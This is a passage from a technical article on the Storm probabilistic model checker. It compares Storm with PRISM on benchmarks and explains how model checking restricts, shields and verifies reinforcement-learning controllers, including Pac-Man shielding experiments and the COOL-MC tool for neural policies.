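With default settings, about one in twenty of Storm's answers was wrong. Sound methods halved the number of errors and solved just as many instances. They often took hardly any longer, but the comparison favours them slightly because Hensel and colleagues ran them at a precision of only 10⁻³ and the ordinary methods at 10⁻⁶. The two remaining errors presumably come from rounding. Exact arithmetic produced no errors, but it solved 30 fewer instances than the default.

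The automatic engine solved 84 instances, which is impressive because choosing the best configuration for each instance with hindsight would have solved 87. It may do noticeably worse on a new kind of model, though, because the developers both trained and scored its decision tree on QComp benchmarks. The tree has 30 leaves for about 100 instances, or roughly three per leaf, so it could have memorised a good deal. The developers limited it to four choices to reduce this risk, but they give no score for models left out of the training.

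It is still a reasonable place to start. When a result matters, it makes sense to rerun Storm with a sound method, and with exact arithmetic if the model is small enough. If memory runs out, the hybrid engine or bisimulation is worth trying, especially on models built from many similar parts.

### Storm against PRISM

There are three published comparisons on standard problems, and their results depend heavily on who chose the settings.

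| Test | Tasks | Solved by Storm | Solved by PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 2017, best engine for each task | 380 | 361 | 346 |
| QComp 2019, default settings | 43 | 37 | 39 |
| QComp 2019, tuned for each task | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| QComp 2020, sound methods, automatic engine | 43 | 42 | 36 |
| QComp 2020, sound methods, default settings without automatic engine | 43 | 36 | 36 |
| QComp 2020, sound methods, tuned without automatic engine | 43 | 42 | 38 |

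Storm's developers, Dehnert and colleagues, ran the first test themselves for the paper that introduced the tool. They used 24 models from PRISM's benchmark collection with 82 properties, and compared engines that work in similar ways, such as PRISM's explicit engine and Storm's sparse engine. Storm was faster on most tasks, but its hybrid engine tended to be slower than its PRISM counterpart on large continuous-time Markov chains. The totals in the table use each tool's best engine for every task, which a user can't identify without trying them all first.

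QComp 2019 tested default settings as well. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues report on nine tools and 100 instances in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*. PRISM did slightly better than Storm with default settings and slightly worse once experts had tuned both, though a gap of two tasks in 43 doesn't mean much either way. Hahn and colleagues also judged PRISM "clearly" the most usable tool. It had a graphical interface, extensive documentation and ready-made downloads for every major platform. Storm had no Windows version, and the default way to install it was a long build from source code.

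By the next year the organisers had become worried about wrong answers. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, describe how QComp 2020 sorted the tools into tracks according to the guarantees they gave. The table shows the track for sound methods, which required a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶. In their default configurations, the two tools gave only one wrong answer there, which came from Storm without the automatic engine. Storm was the only entrant in the track for exact results, and all its results were correct. Rounding caused errors in another track, for methods that would be exact if computers did not round. Storm gave three wrong answers there, and seven without the automatic engine.

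The 2020 results suggest that Storm's lead comes mostly from having several good engines and picking the right one. With fixed default settings, Storm only tied with PRISM. The automatic engine solved exactly as many tasks as hand-tuning did, as one would expect from a decision tree trained on the same benchmark set. Budde and colleagues had a different concern, that automatic choice blurred the contest's distinction between default and tuned settings, so they left the automatic engine out of the pool when working out which tool was fastest on each instance.

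The contests warrant some caution because participants nominated the instances and knew the final list in advance. Tim Quatmann, a Storm developer, also co-organised the 2019 contest, and both organisers of the 2020 contest had entered their own tools. But David Parker, who submitted PRISM, co-authored both reports, so he had the chance to object on PRISM's behalf.

The 43 shared instances also leave out every model that PRISM can't read, including Markov automata. This is fair for comparing speed, but it doesn't show a practical advantage of Storm, which supported 96 of the 100 instances in 2019, while PRISM supported 58.

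All these results are old. The QComp 2019 entry was Storm 1.3.0 and the configuration tests used 1.6.2, while the current version is 1.14.0. Volk and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Storm "excels in performance", but the benchmark page on Storm's website lists nothing more recent than QComp 2020.

QComp 2023 replaced the standard comparison with harder problems, which Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) divide into ten categories in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*. In one category, Storm, PRISM and EPMC answered 46 questions about whether a single policy can meet several targets at once. Storm was the fastest overall, but the tools gave conflicting answers to 12 of the questions. The organisers kept those 12 in the speed comparison because it was hard to establish which answers were correct. All three tools used methods based on value iteration. For yes-or-no questions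 like these, I would put more weight on the 12 conflicts than on the speeds.

### What PRISM can do and Storm can't

In 2017, Dehnert and colleagues listed several things that PRISM or its extension PRISM-games could do and Storm could not. Two of the main gaps have since closed. By 2020, when Hensel and colleagues first circulated their article, Storm could handle questions with several goals, but it still lacked *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which expresses requirements on a whole run, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Checking an LTL formula means translating it into an automaton, which can be enormous, and analysing the automaton together with the model. By 2023 Storm could do this for MDPs, using an outside program called Spot for the translation.

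In 2023, Storm itself still did not support stochastic games, in which several players with different aims make the choices. TEMPEST, a separate tool built on Storm, handles games in which the players take turns. In the 2023 tests, it outperformed PRISM-games on almost all instances when both stored every state explicitly, but PRISM-games with decision diagrams was faster on most of the larger models. PRISM-games also supports simultaneous moves and equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

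In 2020 Storm could check some probabilistic timed automata, but only after the separate Modest Toolset had converted them to MDPs. Storm also lacked PRISM's general option of estimating a probability from random simulations. A companion program, StormDftRes, now does this, but only for fault trees without repairs.

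## Checking and restricting learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions, receiving rewards or penalties, and gradually favouring the actions with the best results. The policy is often a neural network, and ordinary training does not rule out dangerous actions, either during learning or afterwards.

A model checker can limit what a learner may try, check the finished policy, or produce a simpler controller that people can read. Each use requires someone to supply a model of the learner's environment, usually an MDP. Katoen co-wrote an early paper on limiting learners and several on simpler controllers. He did not co-write the later papers on shields discussed here, or the paper on COOL-MC, a tool for checking neural policies. Two of his co-authors, Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges, continued that work, partly with a group at Graz University of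 Technology.

### Limiting what the learner may try

Suppose a robot has to cross a room where a janitor wanders at random. Its designers know the map and the janitor's habits, but not how much fuel the robot uses on each kind of floor. The robot has to learn this by driving over the floors, without running into the janitor.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) solve this with a *permissive scheduler* ("scheduler" is another word for policy). It allows a set of actions in each state rather than one, and it is safe if every policy that keeps to the allowed actions is safe. In their example, a policy chooses *a* or *b* in one state and *c* or *d* in another, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. Choosing *a* and *c* gives 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Each action belongs to some safe policy,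 but allowing all four would let the learner combine *a* with *c*. The scheduler therefore has to forbid *a* or *c*, which also rules out a safe policy.

To find such a scheduler, they used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Z3 decides which actions to allow and gives each state a number p(s). This number must be 1 in the bad states and at most the permitted risk in the initial state. Every state needs at least one allowed action, and every allowed action α must satisfy

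p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, α, s′) · p(s′).

Then p(s) is an upper bound on the risk from s, however the learner mixes the allowed actions. (Optimistic value iteration accepts a guess for the same reason.)

The robot now learns the lowest-cost policy it can find within these limits, discovering the real costs as it goes. The program then computes the lowest-cost policy for the whole MDP, ignoring safety and assuming the lowest possible cost for anything the robot hasn't tried. No safe policy can cost less. If the learned policy's cost matches this lower bound, or is low enough for the user, the search ends. Otherwise Z3 excludes the policy and looks for another permissive scheduler.

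On a 5-by-5 grid with a permitted collision risk of 0.1, the program found the best safe policy in the first round, with a cost of 88.6. It couldn't prove that this policy was the best, because the lower bound stayed at 84. The method did worse with an exploration vehicle that has to stay in radio contact. The best safe cost was 72.9, and after seven rounds the program had reached 78.2, with a lower bound of only 0.42. The bound was so low because it ignores safety, and a vehicle that never uses its radio has a very low cost.

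All these models had fewer than 1,500 states. The paper doesn't mention Storm, but Storm's website now lists it among papers whose methods are largely available in the program.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, handled far larger models by judging each action separately. For every action, Storm computes the lowest risk of an accident that is still achievable after taking it. The shield then allows an action α if

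δ · risk(α) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Say three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, and δ is 0.5. Dividing the lowest risk by δ gives a limit of 0.04, so the shield blocks the third action. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

The safest action always passes, so the learner always has an action available. But the limit is relative to that action's risk, so the same δ can be strict in one state and lax in another. If some action carries no risk, a δ of 0.5 blocks every action that carries any. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, the same δ gives a limit of 1 and every action passes.

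Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man. The remaining dots affect the score but not safety, so they omitted the dots from the model, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Storm analyzed only ten steps ahead and one ghost at a time, so each calculation covered about a million states. The largest maze required 269,426 such calculations, which took about five and a half hours. The table shows the results during 300 training games.

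| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every case, but the program still hardly ever won against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded. Dealing with the ghosts one at a time may also contribute to the losses, since the best escape from one ghost can lead straight to another.

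### What a shield can promise

The shield calculates the risk of each action as if the learner will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. A learner that keeps taking small risks breaks that assumption. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show this with a process of three steps. The last step carries a 10 percent chance of an accident whatever the learner does. In each of the first two steps, the learner chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10 percent chance of an accident. At the first step, the shield therefore calculates risks of 0.10 and 0.19 for the two actions. With δ = 0.5 the limit is 0.20, so the shield allows both, and the same happens at the second step. A learner that takes the risky action both times has an accident with probability 0.271.

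They also prove that no shield can fully repair this. If a coin toss sends the learner into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain disaster, and the permitted risk is 0.5, then a policy may take the bad door in one room but not in both. Whether the shield should block the bad door in the first room therefore depends on what the learner would have done in the second, which the shield cannot observe. As with actions a and c, any shield must either let some unsafe policy through or interfere with some safe one.

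Heck and colleagues restrict the learner with a shield that at first allows only the safest actions. The shield then checks choices the learner has tried to make and adds each one if the worst-case risk across all allowed choices stays within the permitted limit. They tested it on models with up to 87,000 states, using Storm for the model checking. In a power-management model with a permitted risk of 0.05, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.479. A variant of the threshold rule that compares differences instead of ratios left this risk unchanged. The new shield lowered it to 0.047 and still allowed 84 percent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 percent for a shield that allows only the safest actions.

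Tempest, the Storm-based tool for games, also computes shields. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) used it for a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. Their shield blocks an action if the risk over the next 20 steps would exceed a fixed limit even if the drone then acted as safely as possible. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than it did without a shield. With a limit of zero, it had to fly all the way round a building and collected less. A fixed limit also doesn't stop small risks from adding up. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because permissive schedulers, an alternative, tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

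A shield can give a stronger guarantee when the requirement is absolute. Carr, Junges and colleagues built one for POMDPs, in which the learner can't see the exact state, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). It tracks every state the system might be in and allows an action only if, whatever the learner observes next, some policy can still avoid all bad states with certainty and reach the goal with probability 1. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

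The experiments used agents trained in six small grid worlds. Storm linked the model, the shield and the learning software, and a solver for logical constraints performed the main computation for the shield. The table gives the average number of episodes, out of 5,000, in which one of the learning algorithms broke the safety rule.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
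|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last row is more informative than the zeros, which follow from the mathematics. An agent that slowly loses its shield learns to do without it almost completely. The shield also often sped up learning, because the agent wasted less time on crashes. It helped little in a world where the goal was hard to find and the shield rarely had to intervene.

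### Checking a finished policy

Five violations may still be too many, and plenty of policies are trained without a shield. The alternative is to check the policy itself. Holding the policy fixed leaves a Markov chain, as with the Orchard policies. For this step, the policy can be a table or a neural network.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that uses Storm to check neural network controllers. The tool starts in the initial state, gets an action from the network, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, and Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

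In one experiment, a network was trained for 100,000 episodes on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses slippery ice to fetch a Frisbee. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the trained agent falls into the water. No policy is better at fetching the Frisbee. Solving the Bellman equations for the standard four-by-four map gives a maximum success probability of 14/17, or about 0.82, which the network achieved.

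Fixing the policy also saves memory. One collision-avoidance model had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm to handle on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Fixing the trained policy reduced the model to 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. Building the chain took 52 minutes, presumably because the tool has to query the network in every state, and checking it took less than four. On a slightly larger grid, the check failed.

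COOL-MC can also test a policy with poorer sensors. If a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the network would choose at any of these levels. The result is again an MDP, for which Storm computes the best and worst cases. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines Storm's check of the Markov chain with an analysis of the network's neurons.

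### Controllers small enough to read

Model checking computes the risk of a neural policy but doesn't explain the policy's choices. One way to address this is to search for a small controller from the start, which for POMDPs usually means limiting the controller's memory.

Suppose a robot passes through two cells that look the same. It must go forward in the first and turn in the second, or it will crash. Without memory, the robot must go forward with the same probability x in both cells, so it succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. With one bit of memory, it can go forward with a different probability y in the second cell. It then succeeds with probability x(1 − y), which is 1 when x = 1 and y = 0.

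In general, each combination of observation and memory content gets its own unknown probabilities, and the POMDP becomes a parametric Markov chain. Designing a controller then means choosing good values for the parameters. This approach comes from *Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2018), which Katoen co-wrote. Storm's website lists it among papers that use Storm for their computations. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper that searches for the values by gradient descent, improving the result in small steps. Such a search can get stuck at a mediocre controller. Storm can still compute exactly how good that controller is, but this doesn't rule out a better one.

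PAYNT, which Katoen also helped to develop, searches among controllers of a fixed shape, such as decision trees of limited depth. Even a tree with three tests and four leaves allows 16,000 variants if there are ten possible tests and two actions. To avoid trying them one by one, PAYNT first allows a separate choice in every state among the options that the variants offer, which gives an MDP for Storm to solve. If even the best policy of this MDP isn't good enough, PAYNT can discard all the variants at once. Otherwise it may have to split them into smaller groups and repeat the check, much as parameter lifting splits a range. A short rule like the one PAYNT found for Orchard may perform worse than the best policy, but Storm can evaluate both, so the user can see the difference.

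### When the model is wrong or missing

These guarantees hold for the model, not necessarily for the real system. If the model leaves out a danger, the shield does not protect the learner from it and Storm underestimates the risk. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the system's camera software recognises an obstacle. Small omissions also matter more over longer runs. An omitted fault with a probability of 0.001 per step has a probability of about 0.01 of occurring within ten steps, but 0.63 within 1,000 steps. Jansen and colleagues cite this build-up of errors as one reason to look only a few steps ahead.

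One reply is that a model only needs to include what affects safety. A model of Pac-Man, for example, can include the ghosts and leave out the dots. This makes modelling much easier, but somebody still has to know what affects safety, which is much less obvious for a car in traffic than for Pac-Man.

Uncertain probabilities are a smaller problem than missing transitions. Interval models allow each probability to vary within a range, and the shield of Carr and colleagues doesn't use probabilities. If a requirement only forbids bad states, their shield remains valid when the model includes impossible transitions, but may fail when it omits a possible one. Intervals don't help with missing transitions either, and wide intervals can make the worst case too pessimistic to be useful.

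The model can also be learned from data. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn a probabilistic model of the environment and compute shields from it. They also describe earlier work that regularly updates the transition probabilities from observations and recomputes the shield. More recent examples include *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers learning from recorded data alone.

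Learned models are least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety, because the data contain few examples of rare accidents. After 10,000 independent trials without an accident, the true probability of an accident per trial could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Without a good simulator, more examples can come only from real accidents. The environment may also change after the data are collected.

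The main obstacle to applying these methods to large neural systems such as ChatGPT is the lack of a model of their surroundings. People can type anything into a chatbot, and nobody can list the possible states of a conversation, give their probabilities or mark all the harmful ones. The size of the network matters less, since COOL-MC only queries the network for actions and a shield works with any policy. None of the experiments described here involved a language model.

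The methods could still be useful where such a system controls something narrow. If a language model steers a warehouse robot, a shield can block dangerous movements without a model of the language model, as long as someone can model the warehouse. The shield would not stop the same system from giving the staff harmful advice.
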